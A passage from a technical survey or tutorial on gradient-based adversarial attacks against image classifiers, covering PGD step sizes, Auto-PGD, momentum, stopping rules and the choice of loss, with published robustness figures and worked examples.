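A pixel can move at most αT in T steps of size α. If it starts at its original value, reaching the edge of the budget requires αT ≥ ε and takes ⌈ε/α⌉ steps if its gradient entry never changes sign. A random start may place the pixel at the opposite edge, in which case αT must be at least 2ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) meets this condition exactly, with 40 steps of size 2ε/40. The table compares its settings with those from other experiments.

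| Experiment | ε | α | T | αT/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, BIM on ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Dong and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | ε/T | 10 | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 hardest test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
| *Attacking the Madry Defense Model* | 0.1 to 1.0 | 2ε/40 | 40 | 2 |

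Mądry and colleagues used random starts, so their 40-step MNIST attack could not always move a pixel as far as the budget allowed. The distance from a uniform random start to a given edge of the budget is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2ε. The 40 steps can move a pixel by 0.4 in total, so with a budget of 0.3 it can reach a given edge with a probability of 0.4/0.6, or 67%, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. With seven steps on CIFAR-10, the probability is 14/16, or 88%. This may partly explain why accuracy fell when they ran more steps, from 93.2% to 91.8% on MNIST and from 50.0% to 45.8% on CIFAR-10. Longer runs also give the attack more chances to correct the direction in which it moves each pixel, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

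If α = ε/T, as Dong and colleagues set it, no pixel can leave the budget, so the attack needs no clipping to ε. But if one step moves a pixel in the wrong direction, the pixel ends at least 2α short of the limit, because there are no spare steps to make up the distance. *PGD-Imp* (2024) also makes the steps add up to ε, but it varies their sizes by choosing a weight for each step and scaling the weights to that total. With a budget of 8 and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the steps would be 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. The method is meant to produce perturbations that are hard to see, so leaving some pixels short of the limit is an advantage.

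Steps can also be too large. In the two-pixel example, the budget was 10, the attack succeeded when the lead dropped below zero, and the best value for b was 4. With α = 3 instead of 2, b can never land on 4. It alternates between 3 and 6:

| Step | (a, b) | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (9, 3) | 0.075 |
| 4 | (10, 6) | 0.1 |
| 5 | (10, 3) | −0.125 |
| 6 | (10, 6) | 0.1 |
| 7 | (10, 3) | −0.125 |

A five-step attack can succeed where a six-step attack that returns its last image fails, so an attack should keep the best image it has found.

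At α = 2ε, a single step can move a pixel from anywhere in its interval to either end. After every step, each pixel is therefore at +ε or −ε, unless its gradient entry is exactly zero or the valid pixel range prevents it. The attack then moves only between corners of the box, which Croce and Hein compare to an informed random search.

The paper that introduced Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs, also reports tests of PGD with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, using 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows the robust accuracies of four CIFAR-10 models, each named after the researchers who proposed it. The last column gives the results for Auto-PGD.

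| Model | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Pang and colleagues (2019) | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |
| Wang and Zhang | 61.92% | 60.61% | 54.96% | 57.19% |

The step size barely affected results on the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues. It strongly affected results on the other three models, though not all in the same direction. Croce and Hein suspect that defences against which a step size of 2ε works best suffer from gradient masking, which makes the gradient a poor guide to adversarial examples without removing them. A tester has to try more than one step size to notice this.

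### Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step

Auto-PGD begins with large steps, to explore the whole budget, and shortens them when progress slows. Only the number of iterations N is left for the user to choose. Under an L∞ budget, each iteration first takes an ordinary step of size η and then mixes in some of the previous move:

z = Clip( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + 0.75 (z − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

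The step size η starts at 2ε. The algorithm decides whether to halve it only at certain checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For N = 100, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
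- The algorithm did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The attack must therefore raise the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps to keep its initial step size past iteration 22. The other condition detects cycling, where most steps raise the loss but an occasional large drop cancels the gains. Auto-PGD also returns to the image with the highest loss so far whenever it halves η, because a finer search makes most sense around the best point.

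The two-pixel example shows why this works. For simplicity, the calculation here leaves out the mixing with the previous move. With steps of 3, the best lead was −0.125, at (10, 3). Steps of 1.5 from there take b to 4.5, with a lead of −0.181. Steps of 0.75 from that point take b to 3.75, with a lead of −0.195, close to the best possible lead of −0.2.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, which used the three step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 models defended against L∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but its average advantage was small. It left a mean robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the fixed version that was most often best. A sensible fixed step is thus nearly as good on a typical adversarially trained model. Auto-PGD's main benefit is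 that the tester does not have to find a sensible step size for each new model.

Auto-PGD remains in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as part of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and as still having only one free setting, the number of iterations. Other schedules lower the step size at a pace fixed in advance. One listed in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) follows a cosine curve from 2ε down to 0. Such schedules do not adjust if the attack is still making good progress with large steps or has already stopped making progress.

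### Momentum

Dong and colleagues add momentum to the gradients instead of the positions. With μ for a decay factor, their attack keeps a running sum g, starting from zero:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it keeps one step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the running total of gradients. With μ = 0, past gradients have no effect and the attack is the same as BIM.

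Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient entries over four steps are 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running sums are 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, so momentum moves the pixel up four times. Momentum can carry the attack over a small dip in the loss in the same way.

Momentum can also make the attack overshoot. In the two-pixel example with α = 2 and μ = 1, b passes its best value of 4 and reaches 8 before turning back. The attack succeeds at step seven, two steps later than BIM.

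Momentum adds little when the attacker has full access to the target. Against four ordinary ImageNet models, BIM already succeeded on 98.6% to 100% of images, and momentum did not raise these rates. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained models, Croce and Hein found that momentum with steps of ε/4 lowered robust accuracy from 90.88% to 90.29% on MNIST and from 44.83% to 44.81% on CIFAR-10. Momentum helps much more when the attack is transferred to other models. Across all pairs of the four ImageNet models, it raised BIM's success rates from 16–38% to 36–70%. The choice therefore matters much less to a developer testing their own model than to an attacker who has to work on a substitute.

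### How many steps to run

In recent tests on adversarially trained models, extra attack steps soon stopped helping. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples, including some saved from earlier rounds of training. They then attacked it at ε = 8/255 with increasing numbers of steps or restarts.

| Random starts | Steps per run | Total steps per image | Robust accuracy |
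|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 52.23% |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 52.13% |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 52.10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 52.10% |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 51.94% |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 51.86% |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 51.82% |

Going from 40 steps to 1,000 changed the result by 0.13 points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images, for 25 times the computation. Restarting the attack was more efficient, as five runs of 40 steps found more adversarial examples than one run of 1,000. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* likewise reports only a marginal drop between 100 and 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

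Mahdi and colleagues take the small drop as evidence that their model is free of gradient masking, but this evidence is weak. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations at almost any fixed step size, and they warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps. A plateau can be misleading. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD and all six fixed-step versions of PGD left a model proposed by Pang and colleagues in 2020 with 86% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced it to zero. More steps would not have revealed this weakness, because the problem was the loss. A version of Mahdi and colleagues' own model with longer training also did worse under AutoAttack, scoring 49.79%, compared with 52.97% under 40 steps of PGD with five restarts.

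It makes sense to raise the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, then use any remaining computation for restarts or a different attack. The available computation limits how many steps and restarts a tester can run. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that testing one image with 20 to 100 steps takes 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying it once, at two passes per step.

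To find computation that could be saved within the attack steps, they measured how much each layer's activations (the values it computes) changed from one step to the next in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last layer of an adversarially trained model, the change was 6.5% at first and 0.6% three steps later. In an ordinary model, it fell by a smaller proportion, from 38.5% to 8.1%. They conclude that much of the computation is redundant.

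The Spiking-PGD attack checks how much a layer's input has changed since the previous step. If the relative change is below a threshold, the attack reuses the layer's old output instead of computing a new one. A reused output doesn't depend on the current image, so backpropagation through it would give a gradient of zero. The attack therefore sends the gradient back through the layer as if the layer had computed a new output.

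With the same amount of computation, this approach was stronger than BIM, PGD and momentum on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, especially when the limit allowed only a few full steps. Computation here means the share of operations that the attack carries out in full, which isn't the same as running time. Momentum was the best of the other three, but it too lost much of its strength with few steps. Hou and colleagues write that gradients also settle quickly, but in the ordinary model's last layer, the gradient still changed by 74% between steps at the end of their measurements, so the case for redundancy is weaker for gradients than they suggest.

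Their claim that Spiking-PGD gives comparable results in adversarial training with 30% of the usual computation needs a similar correction. In their detailed results, the setting that used 28% of the computation had a robust accuracy of 43.7%, five points below standard training. Of the settings that matched standard training, the most efficient used 45%, which is still a useful saving.

### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

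A tester who only wants a success rate can save time by stopping on each image as soon as the model misclassifies it. But the stopping point also determines what kind of adversarial example the attack produces. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) compared two versions of the loss-based attack. BIM-A stops at the first misclassification, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of iterations, set well past the point where the average image is first misclassified.

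Feinman and colleagues wanted to detect adversarial examples, and they expected the model to be unusually uncertain about them. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), which reached 98.7%, 82.6% and 92.2% accuracy on clean images, respectively. All three networks used dropout, and the researchers measured dropout variance over 50 passes. They attacked only images that the networks had classified correctly. The table shows the mean L2 norm of the perturbations, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the accuracy that remained.

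| Dataset | FGSM: L2, accuracy | BIM-A: L2, accuracy | BIM-B: L2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.22, 5.87% | 2.62, 0.00% | 5.37, 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.74, 7.03% | 0.48, 0.57% | 2.14, 0.57% |
| SVHN | 7.08, 3.29% | 0.83, 0.00% | 6.56, 0.00% |

BIM-A and BIM-B have the same effect on accuracy, but BIM-B's perturbations are about twice as large on MNIST, four and a half times as large on CIFAR-10 and eight times as large on SVHN. On SVHN, BIM-B's L2 norm of 6.56 over the 3,072 values of an image means a typical change of about 30/255 per value. On CIFAR-10, the typical change was about 10/255 for BIM-B and 2/255 for BIM-A. The paper does not give ε, the step size or the number of iterations for either version, so another team could not reproduce these sizes from it.

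Feinman and colleagues then compared each adversarial image with its original and with a noisy copy. For these attacks, the noise was random and had the same average L2 norm as the adversarial perturbations. The next table shows how often the adversarial image had the higher dropout variance.

| Attack | MNIST, above clean image | MNIST, above noisy copy | CIFAR-10, above clean image | CIFAR-10, above noisy copy |
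|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |

BIM-A behaved as expected, but BIM-B did the opposite on CIFAR-10. For 96% of images, the model's outputs varied less between passes on the wrong answer than they had on the right one. This figure counts images and doesn't measure how much the variance changed.

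The cross-entropy loss keeps rising after the image crosses the decision boundary. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(d)), where d is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. The loss is 0.69 at the boundary, where d is 0, and about 5 at d = 5. Beyond that, it grows by roughly one for each unit of d. An attack that continues to maximise the loss therefore keeps increasing d, and softmax turns a large d into high confidence in the wrong class.

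Dropout variance falls as a result. Suppose that dropout shifts d by one unit up or down between passes, wherever the image is:

| Position of the image | d in two passes | Probability of the wrong class | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly classified | −4 and −2 | 0.018 and 0.119 | 0.0026 |
| At the boundary (BIM-A) | −1 and 1 | 0.269 and 0.731 | 0.053 |
| Far beyond it (BIM-B) | 4 and 6 | 0.982 and 0.998 | 0.00006 |

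At the boundary, the shift is enough to reverse the prediction, so the passes disagree and the variance is about twenty times that of the clean image. Far beyond the boundary, the same shift hardly changes a probability that is already close to one, so the variance falls to about one-fortieth of the clean image's. In a real network, the size of the shifts may also change along the way, so the drop may be smaller.

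This may also explain why the reversal was weaker on MNIST. A model with 98.7% accuracy is probably already very sure of most clean digits, so BIM-B has little room to lower the variance further. The CIFAR-10 model, with 82.6% accuracy, left more room. Feinman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The second quantity they measured behaved differently. For an image x with predicted class t, they took the activations φ(x) of the network's last hidden layer and computed a density:

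K(x) = Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t, and σ sets how quickly each image's influence decreases with distance. A low density means the network's internal representation of x does not resemble its representations of typical members of the class.

For a few MNIST digits, the density fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one over the BIM iterations, and the two curves usually crossed near the iteration at which the prediction changed. So the attack moves the image towards the wrong class in the network's representation, but it does not make the image typical of that class. On CIFAR-10, 98.8% of BIM-B images had a lower density than their originals, compared with 76.4% of BIM-A images. The model made confident predictions on images unlike those it was trained on, and low dropout variance did not reveal this.

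The final detector combined variance and density. It was scored by AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean or noisy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Dataset | BIM-A | BIM-B |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 95.4% |
| SVHN | 82.1% | 99.9% |

Going further past the decision boundary made BIM harder to detect on MNIST but easier to detect on the other two datasets. Such detectors later failed against attackers who knew about them, as did most defences of the period, according to Croce and Hein.

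The best stopping rule depends on what the tester needs. BIM-A suits a search for small perturbations if it starts at the image and takes small steps. It can overshoot the boundary by up to one step, so with α = 8/255 it produces the same size of perturbation for an image that needs a change of 1/255 as for one that needs 8/255. Stopping at the first misclassification is risky against a randomised model, because the model may classify the same image correctly on the next pass. For this reason, Croce and Hein tested randomised defences without one of their four attacks, which returns images on or very near the boundary. They kept the cross-entropy loss for these tests because maximising it lowers the model's confidence in the correct class.

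## Choosing which loss to maximise

The attacks described so far raise the cross-entropy loss, but the loop works with any quantity that has a usable gradient. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) presents two versions of PGD that use the same random start, sign step and clip, and differ only in the formula for the loss L. Changing the loss takes one line of code and adds almost no computation, but it can greatly change the result. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100-step attacks on one CIFAR-10 model and measured 79.12% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss.

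### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for a true class y is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To get its gradient, differentiate with respect to one logit zᵢ. The first term contributes −1 if i is the true class and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. Together they give

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

which is the probability minus the "one-hot" label. You and Lee use the same closed form. The chain rule carries it back to the pixels:

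∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

The last step works because the wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y. Each term in the final sum is the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. If the model gives the true class a probability of 99.99%, the weights add up to only 0.0001, and the gradient shrinks with them. The weights add up to nearly 1 when the model confidently misclassifies the image, so the gradient is weakest when the attack is furthest from succeeding.

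If the logits are 12, 2 and 1 and the first class is the true one, the gradient with respect to the logits is about (−6.2, 4.5, 1.7) × 10⁻⁵. This is small but usable, because BIM keeps only the sign.

Multiplying every logit by ten gives 120, 20 and 10. The rescaled model predicts the same class as the original on every image, because the order of the logits doesn't change. But the exact wrong-class probabilities are now 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so the computer stores the true-class probability as exactly 1, and p_y − 1 becomes exactly 0. The sign of zero is zero, and rescaling the gradient afterwards can't recover the lost information.

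The other two components can also become zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in white-box attacks to this kind of arithmetic and gives the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number as about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The third-class component is smaller than that, so it becomes zero. The second-class component can stay nonzero at reduced precision, but it may become zero when backpropagation multiplies it by small weights.

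Averaging the loss over a batch of images makes this worse because it divides each image's gradient by the batch size. With 128 images, a gradient of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ becomes zero. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes weaker attacks in batches to this averaging, and tests the explanation by removing the division and comparing 16-bit with 32-bit runs. Summing the losses instead avoids the division and doesn't otherwise affect a sign step.

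The gradient's sign can also be wrong before the gradient vanishes. The true-class component rounds to zero once the true class leads by about 17 logits, while the wrong-class components stay nonzero until the lead is around 100. If brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 2 and the second logit at a rate of 1, it widens the lead, so the attack should darken the pixel. But once the true-class component is zero, only the second-class component remains, and its positive sign makes the attack brighten the pixel by a full α.

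Higher precision only raises the lead at which the problem occurs. In 64-bit arithmetic the true-class component disappears at a lead of about 37, well below the 100 in the example. With a 16-bit softmax, a lead of about 8 is enough, so even the original logits of 12, 2 and 1 lose that component.

Taking the sign helps even where the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero, because the sign of any non-zero number is plus or minus one. A tiny gradient is therefore harmless until rounding removes it or distorts its direction. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) goes too far in arguing that taking the sign doesn't help with such gradients.

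Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues. At the model's original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 achieved very little. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. This rescaling alone made the attack far more effective without changing the classifier's decisions, which showed that the model's apparent robustness came largely from limited numerical precision.

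### The margin loss and the difference-of-logits ratio

One remedy is to avoid the softmax altogether. The margin loss is

margin = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who tried several alternatives to cross-entropy. In the example, the loss is −10 before the rescaling and −100 after it. Its gradient with respect to the logits is −1 for the true class, +1 for the highest wrong class and 0 for the rest, however confident the model is. Multiplying the logits by ten therefore does not make the gradient vanish.

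The margin also crosses zero exactly where the prediction changes. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) counts the classifier as fooled when the margin is zero or more. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one. The model classifies an image correctly if it gives the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the loss is 0.92. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0, it misclassifies the image, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the image with the highest cross-entropy would discard the misclassified one, so it should save any misclassified image it finds, whatever the loss.

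With only two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, so both losses give each pixel's gradient the same sign, apart from rounding errors. The signs can otherwise differ only when several wrong classes contribute to the cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) to remove the dependence on scale as well:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

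Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. For logits of 12, 2 and 1, with 12 for the correct class, the loss is −10/11, or about −0.909. Multiplying all three logits by 10 gives −100/110, which is the same value. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one.

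The margin loss is not scale-invariant, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask its gradient. But rescaling the logits by a factor of ten doesn't change a BIM step, because every gradient component keeps its sign. The more important difference between the margin and DLR losses may be the direction of their gradients. At logits of 12, 2 and 1, with the true class first, the DLR gradient is about (−0.008, 0.091, −0.083), so a step along it mostly raises the second logit and lowers the third, and barely changes the first. Near the decision boundary, at logits of 3, 2.9 and −1, the DLR gradient is (−0.244, 0.250, −0.006), which is almost the margin loss's direction.

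### Attacking one wrong class at a time

The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is currently closest, and that may be a class the attack can never reach. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain this with a one-dimensional classifier. In a version with numbers, a single pixel can change by any δ from −10 to 10, and the wrong classes trail the true class by

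second class: z₂ − z_y = −2 + 0.1δ

third class: z₃ − z_y = −6 − 0.7δ

The second class's logit is always at least 1 below the true class's, and is closest at δ = 10. The third class overtakes the true class at about δ = −8.6. BIM starts at δ = 0, where the second class is closer, so with the margin loss it increases δ to 10, where the image is still correctly classified. Cross-entropy depends on both classes, but the third has so little probability that it contributes only about an eighth as much to the gradient as the second, and the attack again increases δ and fails. A run that maximises z₃ − z_y decreases δ from the start and succeeds.

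Gowal and colleagues' attack, MultiTargeted, does this for every wrong class t in turn, with z_t − z_y as the loss, and counts any misclassification as a success. If the model is linear within the budget, each loss is linear too, so no run can get stuck on a local peak and one of them must find the best perturbation. They checked this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with the margin loss and two random starts found 96.16% of the possible adversarial examples, or 92.39% where only one of the wrong classes was reachable. Two runs of MultiTargeted found them all.

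Real networks are not linear, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The table shows robust accuracy under equal computation. The ordinary PGD used here was the best of many tuned versions, and each of its runs began from a random start. MultiTargeted divided the same number of runs among the nine wrong classes.

| Model | ε | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
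| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but more restarts could not match them. On these models, MultiTargeted with one start per class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds. On MNIST the restarts were worth more than the change of loss. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST model behaves much less linearly around its test images, and that MultiTargeted worked better on a smaller, more linear MNIST model. (They used the Adam optimiser for MultiTargeted rather than sign steps, so these figures do not come from the BIM loop itself.)

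The choice of loss can also change how two defences compare. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, a network with added "denoising" blocks appeared more robust than the standard version when attacked with ordinary PGD, but the two did equally well against MultiTargeted.

Croce and Hein adapted DLR in the same way, with a target class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-highest class. With the old denominator, the loss on a correctly classified image would then be −(z_y − z_π₃)/(z_y − z_π₃), which is always −1 and so has zero gradient. The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

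The targeted DLR attack left lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Switching from the untargeted to the targeted attack lowered robust accuracy from 46.03% to 44.28% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and from 48.41% to 35.93% on a model from Kim and Wang. The targeted attack used nine runs and the untargeted one used five, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. On MNIST the untargeted attack was usually better, as in Gowal and colleagues' results.

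### True label or predicted label

Every loss here needs a label y. A tester normally has the true labels, but someone attacking unlabelled images would have to use the model's prediction on the original image. If the model classifies the image correctly, the two labels are the same and so are the attacks. Croce and Hein define their attack only for such images, so the choice of label doesn't affect their comparisons.

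The true and predicted labels differ only on images that the model already gets wrong. Raising the loss for the predicted class moves such an image away from that wrong class and may move it into the correct one. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack using predicted labels fools it on 50 of those but corrects 5 of the other 20. Measuring robust accuracy on the altered images gives 35%. The true figure is at most 30%, because the unaltered versions of those 20 images are within the perturbation budget and already count as errors.

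An attack that uses the predicted label also has to compute it before the first step and then keep it fixed. If the attack recomputes the label at every step, the label changes as soon as the image crosses a decision boundary. The next step then pushes the image away from its new, wrong class, perhaps back to the true one.

### Croce and Hein's comparison of three losses

In 2020, Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 defended models using all three losses. Mean robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. About three-quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss comes from three models on which cross-entropy failed badly, so these averages don't represent a typical model well.

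Individual models are more informative. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4, 100 iterations and five restarts.

| CIFAR-10 model | ε | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 0.031 | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 8/255 | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |
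| Wang and Zhang | 8/255 | 60.66% | 58.46% | 53.27% |
| Pang and colleagues (2019) | 0.02 | 5.44% | 5.57% | 12.38% |

Each of the three losses is the strongest on at least one model. Attacking with either the margin loss or DLR is enough to show that Pang and colleagues' 2020 model is vulnerable, although cross-entropy failed on it at every step size. Cross-entropy is the best of the three by one point on Mądry and colleagues' model.

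Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures were less severe. With the best attack for each loss, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better.

### Switching losses during the attack

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* compares the losses on 25 RobustBench models. Its attack is effectively BIM, with 100 sign steps of ε/4 from the original image and no momentum or restarts. The margin loss beat DLR on all 25 models and cross-entropy on 22, with one tie. DLR's advantage in the 2020 averages therefore doesn't hold for these models, perhaps because none of them has the severe gradient problems that DLR guards against.

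The strongest attacks maximised cross-entropy for the first 50 steps of each run and then the margin loss or DLR for the other 50. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the models, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Cross-entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 52.24% | 52.59% | 53.55% | 50.29% |
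| Zhang and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.78% |
| Addepalli and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.97% | 51.45% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 32.64% | 32.64% | 33.16% | 30.00% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss partway through the attack beat using the better of the two alone on every model, by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.08 on ImageNet, without extra steps. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained nothing. This makes sense if the benefit comes from searching broadly at first and then concentrating on one wrong class. Cross-entropy pulls the image towards all the wrong classes at once, whereas the margin loss concentrates on the closest one, as does DLR near the boundary.

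### Probability margins and rescaled logits

Two newer losses make much the same transition gradually. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, take the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

probability margin = p_max − p_y

where p_max is the highest wrong-class probability. They show that its gradient is p_y times the gradient of −log p_y plus p_max times the gradient of log p_max. The first of these is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second raises the probability of the closest wrong class. When the model is sure of the right answer, p_y is near 1 and p_max near 0, so the attack follows cross-entropy. At the boundary the weights are equal. The two logarithms then add up to z_max − z_y, and the attack follows the margin loss.

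On all 29 leading RobustBench models tested, with the usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy more with the probability margin loss than with cross-entropy, margin or DLR. It beat the best of those three losses by up to about 1.5 percentage points, with the largest gains on ImageNet. But the alternating attack, tested in the same paper, was stronger than PGD with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models.

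Xie and colleagues' full attack did better still, though it adds a first stage that optimises only one half of the margin. Their comparison with an earlier attack that uses the same two stages but the ordinary margin loss is a fairer test of the loss. Accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.55 points lower with the probability margin, and 0.17 points lower on average.

The probability margin doesn't prevent saturation, because it is computed from softmax outputs. With logits of 120, 20 and 10, the true-class component of its gradient rounds to zero, as it does for cross-entropy. All 29 test models were adversarially trained, so the results provide little evidence about models with inflated logits.

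Yu and colleagues address saturation by rescaling the logits before they compute cross-entropy. Their earlier loss, MIFPE (for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), divides every logit by the gap between the top two and treats that gap as a constant when taking the gradient. This division turns logits of 120, 20 and 10 into 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and it turns 12, 2 and 1 into the same values. The resulting probabilities are 0.59, 0.22 and 0.20, which are far from saturation.

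The 2025 paper replaces the fixed gap of 1 with a value t*, recalculated at every step to minimise the rounding error relative to the gradient. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, this means maximising t(1 − p), where p is the top class's probability after rescaling. In the example, t* is about 1.4, which raises t(1 − p) only from 0.41 to 0.44, so the new version, T-MIFPE, adds little. The table shows robust accuracy after 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size, alongside AutoAttack's result.

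| Model | ε | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, MNIST | 0.3 | 93.69% | 93.88% | 94.49% | 93.63% | 93.62% | 92.71% |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.85% | 55.22% | 55.97% | 53.67% | 53.66% | 53.42% |
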